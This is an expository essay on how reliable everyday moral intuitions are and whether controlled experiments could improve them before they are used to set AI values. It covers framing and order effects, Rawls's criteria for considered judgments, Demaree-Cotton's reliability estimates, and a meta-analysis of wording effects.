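# The Reliability of Everyday Moral Intuitions and Whether Experimental Settings Can Improve Them

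## What moral intuitions are and how they could guide an AI system

A moral intuition is a quick, unreasoned and fairly confident judgment that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Philosophers use such judgments as evidence for and against moral theories, and psychologists study how people form them and what makes them change. Some researchers in AI ethics also want to use them to decide which values AI systems should follow. The worry is that these judgments can shift with the wording of a question, the order of the cases, or the mood and interests of the person judging. One proposal is to collect the judgments in experiments that keep such influences out.

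Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, retell a case they heard from a kidney transplant surgeon. Someone woke the surgeon at 3 a.m. to say that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because the chance of a successful transplant was falling. He was groggy, he had no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

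Suppose the surgeon is fond of Patient A and would like her to get the kidney. That is a personal preference. Suppose he also has an immediate, firm sense that Patient B ought to get it, because B is thirty and A is seventy. That is a moral intuition. It concerns what should happen rather than what he would like to happen, and he can have it while wishing he did not. If he then slept, read both charts, talked to a colleague and still thought B should come first, he would hold a considered judgment, which is a moral judgment that a person makes or keeps after reflection, under conditions thought good for judging.

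The surgeon reaches the same verdict on B at 3 a.m. and at noon, but he reaches it in different ways, and these differ in reliability. A way of forming judgments is more reliable the more likely it is to give correct ones. Researchers have no known correct answers to compare with judgments in cases like this, so they test reliability by checking whether irrelevant factors change the answer. Good conditions are also a matter of degree. A hospital ethics committee has more time than the surgeon had, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that its members rarely review all the information carefully, often meet too briefly to hear everyone, and can fall into groupthink.

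Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), philosophy researchers at North Carolina State University, give a more technical definition of intuition in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*. They define it as having moral content, being automatic (it arrives fast and without effort) and being strong (the person feels confident of it, unlike a guess). Intuitions in this sense can extend beyond single cases. People can have them about torturing a cat for fun, about whether ChatGPT ought to refuse requests for help in building lethal weapons, or about an abstract principle, such as the claim that consequences alone make an action right.

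### How moral judgments enter AI systems

Choosing values for an AI system is a different task from building them in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical part of the problem from the normative part, which is deciding what values or principles, if any, people ought to encode in artificial agents. Value specification refers to this normative part, which Cecchini and colleagues call value setting and contrast with value implementation.

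More capable AI models still need guidance on ethical trade-offs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but that it does not determine which trade-offs to make in ethics. In the kidney case, for example, no amount of medical data can settle whether five more years on the waiting list should outweigh a twenty-year difference in age.

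As of late 2026, human moral judgments reach AI systems mainly through ratings, fitted models, public consultations and written principles. Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot toward answers that this model scores highly. Raters usually judge an answer as a whole, so their choices reflect their taste in tone and length as well as their sense of right and wrong.

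Researchers have also fitted models to survey answers about specific moral choices. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors do not match them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the largest possible set of transplants, but several sets can tie, so it needs a way to choose among them. The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count. The facts people most often said should count were age, health-related behavior and general health. The researchers then showed 289 other people all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients and asked who in each pair should get the kidney. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old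 heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

From these answers the researchers estimated a score *p* for each patient profile, so that the chance of people choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). The top profile scored 1 and the runner-up about 0.24, which predicts that people would choose the top profile over the runner-up 81% of the time. In a simulated exchange that used the scores to break ties, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Without the scores, the ordinary algorithm had matched about 62% of every group. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same matches. An error that exaggerated how strongly people favor one patient without changing the ranking would therefore have done little harm here, but an error that swapped two patients' ranks could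 have changed who got a kidney.

Freedman and colleagues offered all this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants took seven minutes on average to complete the survey, or at most about fifteen seconds a choice, so many of their answers must have been close to intuitions. Researchers can also use people's answers to such dilemmas to evaluate language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that leading models diverge from human judgment on kidney choices, and proposes fine-tuning (further training) to bring them closer.

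Public consultations ask a wider range of people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and some led OpenAI to change the document.

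Participants ranked the replies by their own preference, as instructed. OpenAI concedes that they judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more context and time. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes a far larger exercise in which 81,000 users in 159 countries were asked what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, but this wish is little evidence of what they think an AI system ought to do when two people's interests conflict.

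Written principles are the most explicit way to guide an AI system. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. It developed the text with outside experts in areas where AI models pose higher risks, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Anthropic therefore now uses the document for some of the work that human raters used to do. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens have written parts of it. The October 2026 revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. A model should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people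 choose and act for themselves, and take care over those its work affects. The drafters' own moral intuitions presumably shape documents like these, since somebody has to judge which answers are acceptable, but nobody measures those intuitions or checks them for error.

### The three-step proposal

Cecchini and colleagues want to make that input deliberate and to filter it. They first criticize two simpler methods. A committee of experts could choose the principles, but experts who agree on words like justice and privacy still disagree about what to do when the two conflict, and people may refuse to use machines that serve values they do not share. Developers could instead infer values from what most people prefer, but that risks exploiting minorities and treats every preference as equally rational.

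The alternative from Cecchini and colleagues begins with experiments in which researchers ask people from many social groups and regions moral questions about AI, some specific and some general, and record their intuitions. Getting people to state their moral judgments is called elicitation. Cecchini and colleagues see a role for interviews and questionnaires, but they think that only well-designed experiments control the surroundings well enough to give stable answers. They want to take "the best from" people's moral views rather than record public opinion neutrally, so they rely on debiasing, which is any procedure meant to reduce a known systematic error in judgment.

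The next step is justification, in which researchers look for the reasons behind the intuitions that remain, connect judgments about cases with general principles, and open the results to criticism from colleagues. Psychological theory helps them identify what people are responding to. The paper favors a model that separates the agent, the deed and the consequences. In the case of a self-driving car, researchers can use this model to distinguish reactions to the car's driving style and reliability, to its compliance with traffic rules, and to whether anyone crashed.

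Some conflicts will remain after both steps. For instance, some people see automated driving mainly as public transport and others see it as private car ownership, and both groups may have good reasons and no detectable bias. Cecchini and colleagues leave such conflicts to politics, and expect the United States and the European Union to settle some of them differently.

Preferences are easier to collect than intuitions, but Cecchini and colleagues start from intuitions mainly because of their moral content. They cite evidence from anthropology and evolutionary psychology that many cultures regard helping one's group, returning favors and dividing resources fairly as good. From this they argue that people who judge morally will lean toward cooperative solutions, while people who consult their own desires will compete. This is plausible, but it helps little in the kidney case, because giving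 the organ to the patient who has waited longest and giving it to the patient who will gain the most years of life are both recognizable ways of sharing fairly. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that people understand cooperation differently.

A second advantage of moral intuitions is that they are spontaneous. People need no training in ethics to react to a case, so almost everyone can take part in the process. A quick judgment can still be sensitive to reasons. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that people's verdicts can follow a moral principle that they cannot state afterward. This suggests that good quick judgments are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

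Strong intuitions, meaning moral judgments that a person holds confidently, tend to stay the same over time and across circumstances, so they probably express the person's values better than a passing preference does. An experimenter can identify them by asking how right an answer feels. But firmly held prejudices are stable too, and Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that intuitions can be racist or misinformed. Their argument gives good reason to think that intuitions represent people's moral views better than preferences do, but much weaker reason to think that those views are correct, so the case for correctness depends mostly on the experiments.

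In their summary, they concede that moral intuitions are "not extremely reliable per se (especially in everyday environments)", but they are "moderately optimistic" that suitable experimental settings can improve them. They are making two empirical claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that everyday surroundings are worse for moral judgment than other surroundings, and the paper cites no direct comparison for it. The second is that debiasing in an experiment improves intuitions, for which the paper does cite studies.

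### Rawls's competent judges

The idea that moral judgments count as evidence only when people make them under good conditions is old. The American philosopher John Rawls stated it precisely in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). It was his first published article and drew on his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*.

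Rawls begins by defining a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, and can imagine each of the competing interests as if it were his own. The judge is also reasonable, meaning that he looks for reasons on both sides, reconsiders when new evidence arrives, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. Rawls refuses to define competence by a judge's conclusions because he wants to test moral principles against the verdicts of competent judges. The test would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

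Rawls then restricts which of their judgments count. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts and a chance for all concerned to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and competent judges at other times and places must decide similar cases the same way. Last, the judgment must be "intuitive", by which Rawls means that the judge does not reach it by deliberately applying ethical principles. It need not be fast, and a long inquiry may precede it.

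Like Cecchini and colleagues, Rawls requires confidence and objects to bias and self-interest, but he excludes hypothetical cases. He prefers cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life, since people have had an opportunity to reflect on those. By his standard, the 289 people who chose between fictional kidney patients made no considered judgments. The surgeon faced a real conflict, but he doesn't meet Rawls's requirement to inquire into the facts.

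These views could be compatible despite appearing to conflict, because Rawls values familiar problems, while Cecchini and colleagues object to uncontrolled surroundings. An experiment could in principle put familiar problems to people who have time and information. Its weak point would be ecological validity, which is how well behavior in an experiment matches behavior in the situations the experiment represents. Cecchini and colleagues raise this objection to their own view and suggest virtual reality as a partial remedy.

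### Terms for reading the experiments

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who plan to teach an AI system to predict corrected human judgments, note that people judge the same act differently depending on the day, the order of the cases and the wording. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same case in different words. For example, people may approve of a transplant policy more if they hear that it will save six patients in ten than if they hear that four in ten will die. An order effect is a change caused by the sequence in which people meet the cases. Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently on another occasion.

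To detect such shifts, researchers choose between two designs. In a between-subjects design, one group reads "six will live", another reads "four will die", and the researchers compare the average answers. Participants cannot notice the change in wording because they see only one version, but researchers cannot tell which individuals would have changed their minds. In a within-subjects design, the same people answer both versions, so researchers can see whose answers change. However, some people will remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which hides part of the effect.

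Researchers usually measure the size of a shift with Cohen's *d*, an effect size equal to the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If one group rates a policy 4.6 on average on a seven-point scale, another rates it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random member of the first group gives a higher rating than a random member of the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. A shift of that size could easily change the majority view on a closely divided question, but would hardly matter where nearly everyone agrees.

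Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, but bias needs a different remedy. Noise is scatter in the answers, and bias is error that pushes them in one direction. If a person's ratings of the same case scatter by about one point from day to day, the average of four independent ratings scatters by only about half a point, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. If the wording pushes every rating up by half a point, the average stays half a point too high however many ratings the researchers collect.

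Careful design can sometimes cancel out a bias in a group's combined answers without removing it from any individual's. Freedman and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients on the screen for half of their participants. Any general tendency to pick the upper patient would largely cancel out in the pooled totals but remain in each participant's answers. That may be good enough for a kidney exchange that follows the group's ranking, but it would not help the surgeon if he wanted to consult a model of his own judgment.

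## How to measure error when there is no agreed right answer

Researchers have no agreed standard for checking moral judgments, so they test whether irrelevant factors affect them. If a change that everyone agrees is morally irrelevant, such as a new wording of the same facts, alters the verdict, then at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

In the trolley problem, a standard test case, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked two groups how strongly they agreed with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups knew that diverting it would save five people and kill one, but agreement averaged +0.65 when the question was worded in terms of saving the five and −0.78 when it was worded in terms of killing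 the one, as Thomas (2008) reports in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*.

Each participant read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Demaree-Cotton (2014) explains in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* why the shift still counts as error. If a woman reads the "kill" version and judges that pulling the lever is wrong, she is committed to the same verdict in any case with no morally relevant difference. Her verdict should not change if someone describes the case to her in a Scottish accent, or if the text says "save". If she would have approved after reading "save", her way of judging produces verdicts that cannot both be true.

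Checking whether judgments change with wording or order can reveal that they are unreliable, but consistent judgments may still be unreliable. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, arguing that whether a moral belief is justified is not a scientific question. For example, someone who condemns interracial marriage regardless of wording or order would pass the test.

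### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against moral intuitionism

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later wrote about the kidney surgeon with Skorburg, turned this test into a philosophical argument in 2008. His target is moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from any other belief. Intuitionists want such beliefs because justification has to stop somewhere. If every moral belief needed support from another, the chain would never end. Miller (2009), in a review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

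1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then they need inferential confirmation to be justified in holding them.
2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. Therefore people need inferential confirmation for their moral intuitions in those circumstances.

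In this debate "framing" covers the order of the cases as well as their wording.

Thomas illustrates the first premise with Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a hundred old thermometers, some of them inaccurate. If enough are, nobody should trust any single one before checking it. The check gives a reason to trust the reading, so the resulting belief rests on an inference. For the second premise, Sinnott-Armstrong imagines Joseph, who thinks a runner is fast if she covers a hundred meters in ten seconds but slow if she takes ten thousand milliseconds, which is the same time. Joseph may be right whenever people give him times in seconds, but his beliefs about running speed as a whole are unreliable. The third premise rests on experiments about trolleys, rescues and lies, and the fourth on their results being public.

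Critics have mostly attacked the step from these experiments to moral intuitions in general. William Tolhurst replied that Sinnott-Armstrong had given no sufficient reason to think that framing produces a significant fraction of ordinary moral intuitions. The experimenters had designed their studies to elicit framing effects, which everyday situations are not designed to do. Russ Shafer-Landau objected that the conclusion covers only "those circumstances" and so adds little to what we already knew. The argument would threaten intuitionism only if it showed that framing effects in many circumstances create a need to confirm every moral belief.

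Sinnott-Armstrong accepted that burden. *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann, 2017) discusses his twelve-step version of the argument from 2011, which relies on an analogy with wine. If you know that 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California, and nothing else about the glass in front of you, you should give a probability of 0.6 that it is Californian. If you then learn that the shop's stock is 99% Italian, you should lower that probability. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that, in the same way, a person who knows that a large share of moral beliefs are false should assume that each of her own is likely to be false until she has evidence that it belongs to a safer class. But a belief that depends on such evidence has inferential support, so intuitionism is false either way.

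Hermann finds it odd to imagine people assigning a probability of being correct to convictions such as "killing for fun is wrong". She also objects that the studies show at most what interferes with true moral belief, not how much moral belief is false. I think the second objection is more serious, because somebody could find the 60% by counting bottles, but nobody has a comparable count of false moral beliefs.

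Cecchini and colleagues need some idea of how often intuitions are wrong, and Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument does not include an estimate. They do not need to settle whether intuitionism is true, because they already propose to look for reasons behind the intuitions they collect.

### Demaree-Cotton's amendment

Demaree-Cotton tries to supply the number. If a change of wording altered one judgment in a thousand, moral intuitions would be subject to framing effects and so unreliable under premise 2. Few epistemologists hold even eyesight to that standard. She therefore amends premise 2 so that intuitions are unreliable if a frame is *sufficiently likely to determine* them. By her definition, a frame determines a person's judgment if changing only the frame would have led the person to make an inconsistent judgment. Premise 3 must then be that frames are sufficiently likely to determine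 moral intuitions in many circumstances, which is much harder to establish.

She estimates the likelihood by subtraction. If 90% of one group call an act right in one frame and 20% of another group call it right in a second frame, she expects that 70 of every 100 people would have given the opposite answer in the other frame.

Her worked example comes from Haidt and Baron (1996). Nick wants to sell his 1984 Mazda, which has 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles because of a manufacturing defect. When Kathy, a possible buyer, asks him which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983, and she buys the car for $4,700. Participants judged Nick's conduct in three versions, in which he and Kathy are strangers, acquaintances or friends. Of those who read about the strangers first, 88% thought he behaved worse if Kathy was his friend than if she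 was a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friends first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's judgment.

She repeated this for every relevant study she knew of that asked for moral judgments and reported usable percentages. The thirty comparisons in which she counts a framing effect fall into these groups:

| Topic of the judgments | What changed | Comparisons | Gap between groups (points) | Unaffected, by subtraction |
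|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs by friends or strangers, authorities or subordinates, acts or omissions | Order | 4 | 22–30 | 70–78% |
| Killing, letting die and moral luck, judged by philosophers and others | Order | 15 | 4–21 | 79–96% |
| Trolley cases, two studies | Order | 3 | 16–23 | 77–84% |
| Trolley cases, one small study | Order | 4 | 28–40 | 60–72% |
| Killing one person to save others | Agent is "you" or a named man | 4 | 25–34 | 66–75% |

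The unaffected share averages 79.8%, with a median of 80%. The average excludes twelve comparisons that showed no significant effect, and including them at their observed gaps would raise it to about 84%. Four of the thirty values fall below 70%, and Demaree-Cotton doubts all four. Three come from the small study, which had only twenty-five people in each order. The fourth comes from varying whether the agent is the reader or a stranger called Jim. She does not regard that change as irrelevant, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's.

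None of the thirty comparisons contrasts a positive wording with a negative one. Demaree-Cotton excluded the best-known experiments of that kind because they asked people to choose an action rather than make a moral judgment. Her 80% figure therefore mainly concerns order effects.

Whether 80% is good enough depends on the standard. Sinnott-Armstrong said that a 45% probability of error is clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to accept 80% for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn, though she admits that her intuitions here are weak. But Thomas quotes Sinnott-Armstrong as also asking for at least a 95% probability of truth, in line with science. McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable rate depends on how much harm the errors would do. A 20% chance that the order of the questions determined the answer seems tolerable in a classroom discussion but far too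 high in a rule for allocating kidneys.

Demaree-Cotton also raises two difficulties that her data cannot resolve. First, several frames may act at once outside the laboratory. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She knew of no research on how frames combine. Second, a 20% average could arise because everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or because a fifth of people are always vulnerable. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The difference matters to researchers who collect moral judgments, because they could try to identify a vulnerable minority but could not screen out a weakness that everyone shares.

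### What the gap between two groups leaves open

A more basic problem with the subtraction is that the 22-point gap in the used-car study is only the smallest share of people who could have changed their answer. Some people might change in the opposite direction to the majority, and opposite changes cancel out in the group averages.

Imagine that the same 100 people could answer in both orders, with no memory of the first attempt. Both columns below fit the results of 88% and 66%:

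| Thinks lying to a friend is worse | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66 | 54 |
| Only with strangers first | 22 | 34 |
| Only with friends first | 0 | 12 |
| In neither order | 12 | 0 |
| **Total who change** | **22** | **46** |

In general, let *p* and *q* be the shares of people who say yes in the first and second frames, and let *a* be the share who would say yes in both. Then *p* − *a* would say yes only in the first frame and *q* − *a* only in the second, so the share who change their answer is *p* + *q* − 2*a*. This share is smallest when *a* equals the smaller of *p* and *q*, its largest possible value, so the minimum is |*p* − *q*|. It is largest when *a* is as small as possible, which is zero if *p* + *q* is at most 1 and *p* + *q* − 1 otherwise, so the maximum is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

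For the used-car case, this means that between 22% and 46% of people would change their answer if the order changed. Across all thirty of Demaree-Cotton's comparisons, the minimum averages 20% and the maximum 69%, so the average share of people unaffected could be anywhere from 31% to 80%. The true share is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range. If people's answers to the used-car case in one order were unrelated to their answers in the other, about 38% would change, and people are presumably more consistent than that. Some people would also change their answer if asked the same question twice, so not every change is due to the frame.

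Demaree-Cotton openly assumes that nobody's judgment changes against the direction of the frame, and her subtraction is correct under that assumption. That assumption may often be roughly true, but between-subjects studies cannot check it. McDonald and colleagues object on similar grounds that a difference between groups is not the same as the chance that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. They add that the subtraction hides differences among people and among kinds of intuition. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both versions.

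Even an exact count of the people who change their answers would overstate the error those changes cause. A person who changes her answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong in one order and right in the other, so she is wrong half the time on average. If 22% of people change, their changes alone produce an average error of 11% across the two orders. That is far below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% and about twice the 5% that his scientific standard would allow.

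People who never change their answer can be wrong too, and in the used-car study many of them may be. Suppose the question has one right answer for everyone. If lying to a friend is worse, 12% were wrong in the first order and 34% in the second, an average of 23%. If it isn't worse, the average is 77%. In another study in Demaree-Cotton's table, 46% of participants found it acceptable to push a man in front of the trolley to save five people when the cases came in one order, and 48% did in the other. The order made almost no difference, but if that question also has one right answer, close to half the participants were wrong, whichever side was right.

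Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that Demaree-Cotton herself conflates consistency with reliability when she concludes that intuitions are about 80% reliable. If 20% of people change their answers and 80% don't, average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how many of the consistent people are wrong.

### Strength of intuition and firm convictions

Andow mainly argues that a frame can cause problems without changing anyone's verdict. Suppose people rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 6, and the average is 1.2 in one frame and 2.5 in another. People tend to disagree in both frames, but less firmly in the second. This matters because people weigh intuitions against each other. Andow imagines John and Jane, who both think that claiming benefits without a legal entitlement is wrong and that the state should help people with certain disabilities.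 John feels the first intuition strongly and the second weakly, and Jane the reverse. Although they agree on both questions, they would probably design quite different benefit systems.

Most of Andow's figures come from the small trolley study, where he calculates large effect sizes (*d* = 0.74 to 0.95). These figures don't separate changes in the strength of a judgment very cleanly from changes in the verdict. In the best example, a man called Karl could open a trapdoor. The average rating was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other, both below the midpoint of 3.5. But the share who said Karl should not open it also rose from 52% to 80%, so the order affected verdicts as well.

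Andow suggests that philosophers could rely on the verdicts of intuition and ignore its strength, though he suspects that they weigh strength without noticing. Cecchini and colleagues would find this suggestion hard to follow, because they use confidence to decide which judgments count as intuitions. If the order of the cases changes how confident people feel, it also changes which judgments count.

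Defenders of moral intuitions can appeal to evidence that people's firmest judgments are the most stable. Shafer-Landau makes a similar appeal in defense of intuitionism, saying that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside morality in which framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes, as on abortion, or feel personally involved. Andow replies that a verdict can stay the same even when its strength changes. If a frame raised every rating by one point on a six-point scale, a person who started at 3 would cross the midpoint and change verdict, while a person who started at 1 would not.

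Sinnott-Armstrong can use the wine example to reply that Shafer-Landau needs evidence that firm convictions form a safer class before he can exempt the belief about torture, and that the belief would then depend on inference. Demaree-Cotton answers that learning that framing effects are weak removes a reason for doubt but doesn't allow anyone to infer that torturing children is wrong, so the belief can still be justified without inference. That seems correct, and it leaves intuitionists with a defense of their most secure beliefs.

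The defense is less useful to anyone who wants guidance on hard choices. A hospital might survey people about whether five more years on the waiting list should outweigh a large difference in age, but it wouldn't need to ask whether torturing children is wrong. On questions like the first, people tend to hold weaker attitudes and see merit in both sides. By Demaree-Cotton's own reasoning, framing effects should be strongest under those conditions.

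### Whether "saved" and "die" describe the same outcome

This method depends on the changed factor being irrelevant, and critics dispute this even for the most famous framing experiment. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told participants about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. The other group chose between program C, under which "400 people will die", and the same gamble described in terms of deaths. In the first group 72% preferred A, but in the second only 22% preferred C. If A and C are the same program, at least half the participants would have chosen differently had they been given the other wording.

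The psychologist David Mandel doubts that readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, he thinks people read "200 people will be saved" (option A) as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" (option C) as "at least 400". On that reading, A might save more than 200 people and C might kill more than 400, so it is sensible to like A and reject C. In one of his experiments, 64% of the 147 participants said they had read the numbers as minimums and 30% as exact. The usual framing effect appeared only in the first group. This is suggestive, but the second group had only about 44 people, and an effect can easily fail to show up in a group that small.

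According to Fisher (2017), A and C are equivalent only if the reader assumes that all 600 people will die unless something else intervenes, and that the programs are the only way to save anyone. The text states neither. But she adds that framing effects also occur with wordings that need no added assumptions, such as a 90% chance of surviving an operation, which can only mean a 10% chance of dying. Mandel's explanation may account for part of the result in the disease problem, but it cannot explain framing effects in general.

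Another objection applies even to exact percentages. The choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can convey information. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may be hinting that this is a good result, and a patient who takes the hint is not being irrational. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge this debate but reply that effects of truly equivalent frames would still show unreliability. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* adds that breaking a rational norm in a contrived experiment does not show that people will perform poorly in their natural surroundings.

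Order effects are open to a similar challenge. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* describe evidence that one trolley case can influence judgments of the next by drawing attention to part of its causal structure. If that part is morally relevant, the people who saw the cases in that order have learned something. The two verdicts still cannot both be right, but the one reached after the comparison may deserve more trust.

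Thomas defends intuitionism by arguing that many framing effects arise because the wording changes what people believe or notice about the facts of a case. They then base their moral judgment on a distorted picture of those facts. Someone who thinks that program A might save 300 people may be judging the program she has in mind perfectly well. Researchers could correct this kind of error by clarifying the facts, without changing anyone's moral views. They can find out how common it is by asking participants, as Mandel did, what they took the numbers to mean.

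## How much wording and order change moral judgments

### The disease problem

In the best-known wording effect, support for the certain program in the disease problem fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) collected these answers for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* from 307 students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

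They explain it by how people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life adds less than the one before. If, for illustration, the felt value of a number of lives grows with its square root, saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain option looks better. In the other wording, losing 400 people for certain feels like −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The word "saved" encourages people to start from 600 deaths, while "die" encourages them to start from none.

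Another of their epidemic questions reverses people's preferences without switching between "saved" and "die". Most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, but most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In a third version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a 10% probability, and people chose which of the first two options to use if it did. The overall chances were again 10% of losing 75 lives and 8% of losing 100, yet people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain. Mandel's suggestion that readers take the numbers as minimums can't easily explain this, because every version describes the outcomes as lives lost.

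The original problem still produces large effects. In a British version published in 2018, with 98 participants, 66% chose the certain program in the "saved" wording and 20% in the "die" wording. Participants also rated how far each outcome counted for or against each program. They gave the 400 deaths more weight against the certain program when the outcome was described as people dying than as people not being saved (*d* = 0.68), but the wording made no clear difference to their ratings of the gamble's outcomes. The effect may therefore come partly from how bad the certain deaths seem, and less from a changed attitude to risk. The "save" and "kill" wordings of the trolley problem support this interpretation, because they changed people's answers even though neither option was a gamble.

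### The average effect of positive and negative wording

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral options in positive terms, such as lives saved, and in negative terms, such as lives lost. In between-subjects experiments, the average effect was *d* = 0.50 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.57).

If the public would split evenly on a transplant policy described neutrally, and attitudes follow a bell curve, two wordings that push attitudes half a standard deviation apart will produce about 60% approval in one wording and 40% in the other. On the same assumptions, Tversky and Kahneman's original result converts to a *d* of about 1.35. The average for all the studies that used their problem unchanged is only 0.55, so the famous percentages overstate the typical effect.

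Even 0.50 is probably too high, because journals tend to publish striking results and small studies that find little may go unpublished. McDonald and colleagues looked for missing studies by plotting each result against its precision. If no studies were missing, large studies should cluster around the true effect, with small ones scattered evenly on both sides. In their plot, small studies with weak effects were scarce. Many results also lay right along the threshold of statistical significance. They suspect this reflects selective publication or researchers adjusting their analyses until the results crossed the threshold.

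They then applied a correction called trim and fill, which sets aside the strongest small-study results that have no weak counterparts, recalculates the average, and repeats this until the plot is symmetrical. It then puts those results back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side. This added 93 imaginary results to about 243 real ones and lowered the average to 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28). At that average, approval in the transplant example would be about 54% with one wording and 46% with the other.

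The corrected figure depends on the assumption that missing studies caused the lopsided plot. If small experiments used stronger wordings than large ones, the correction is too large. It could also be too small, because it doesn't adjust for choices by researchers that may have inflated the published results. McDonald and colleagues put the effect at roughly a quarter to half of a standard deviation, which seems a fair summary for the problems they covered.

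Most of the 243 estimates, however, came from versions of the same problem. Of these, 116 used the disease problem unchanged, and 91 used a variant with, for example, a different number of lives or another catastrophe. The variants produced almost the same average as the original. The variants and the unrelated problems together averaged 0.46. If every estimate counts equally, this implies an average of roughly 0.3 for the 36 estimates from unrelated problems, before any correction for publication bias. This lower figure may be the better guide for a question about kidneys or self-driving cars, although it rests on few estimates.

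The average effect did not differ significantly between scenarios that put human lives at risk (0.51) and those that did not (0.43), but only 25 estimates came from the second kind, too few to rule out a modest difference. Nor did it differ significantly between students and other participants. The results still varied far more than chance would explain. The true effects seem to vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so before correction a new experiment could plausibly find anything from no effect to one twice the average.

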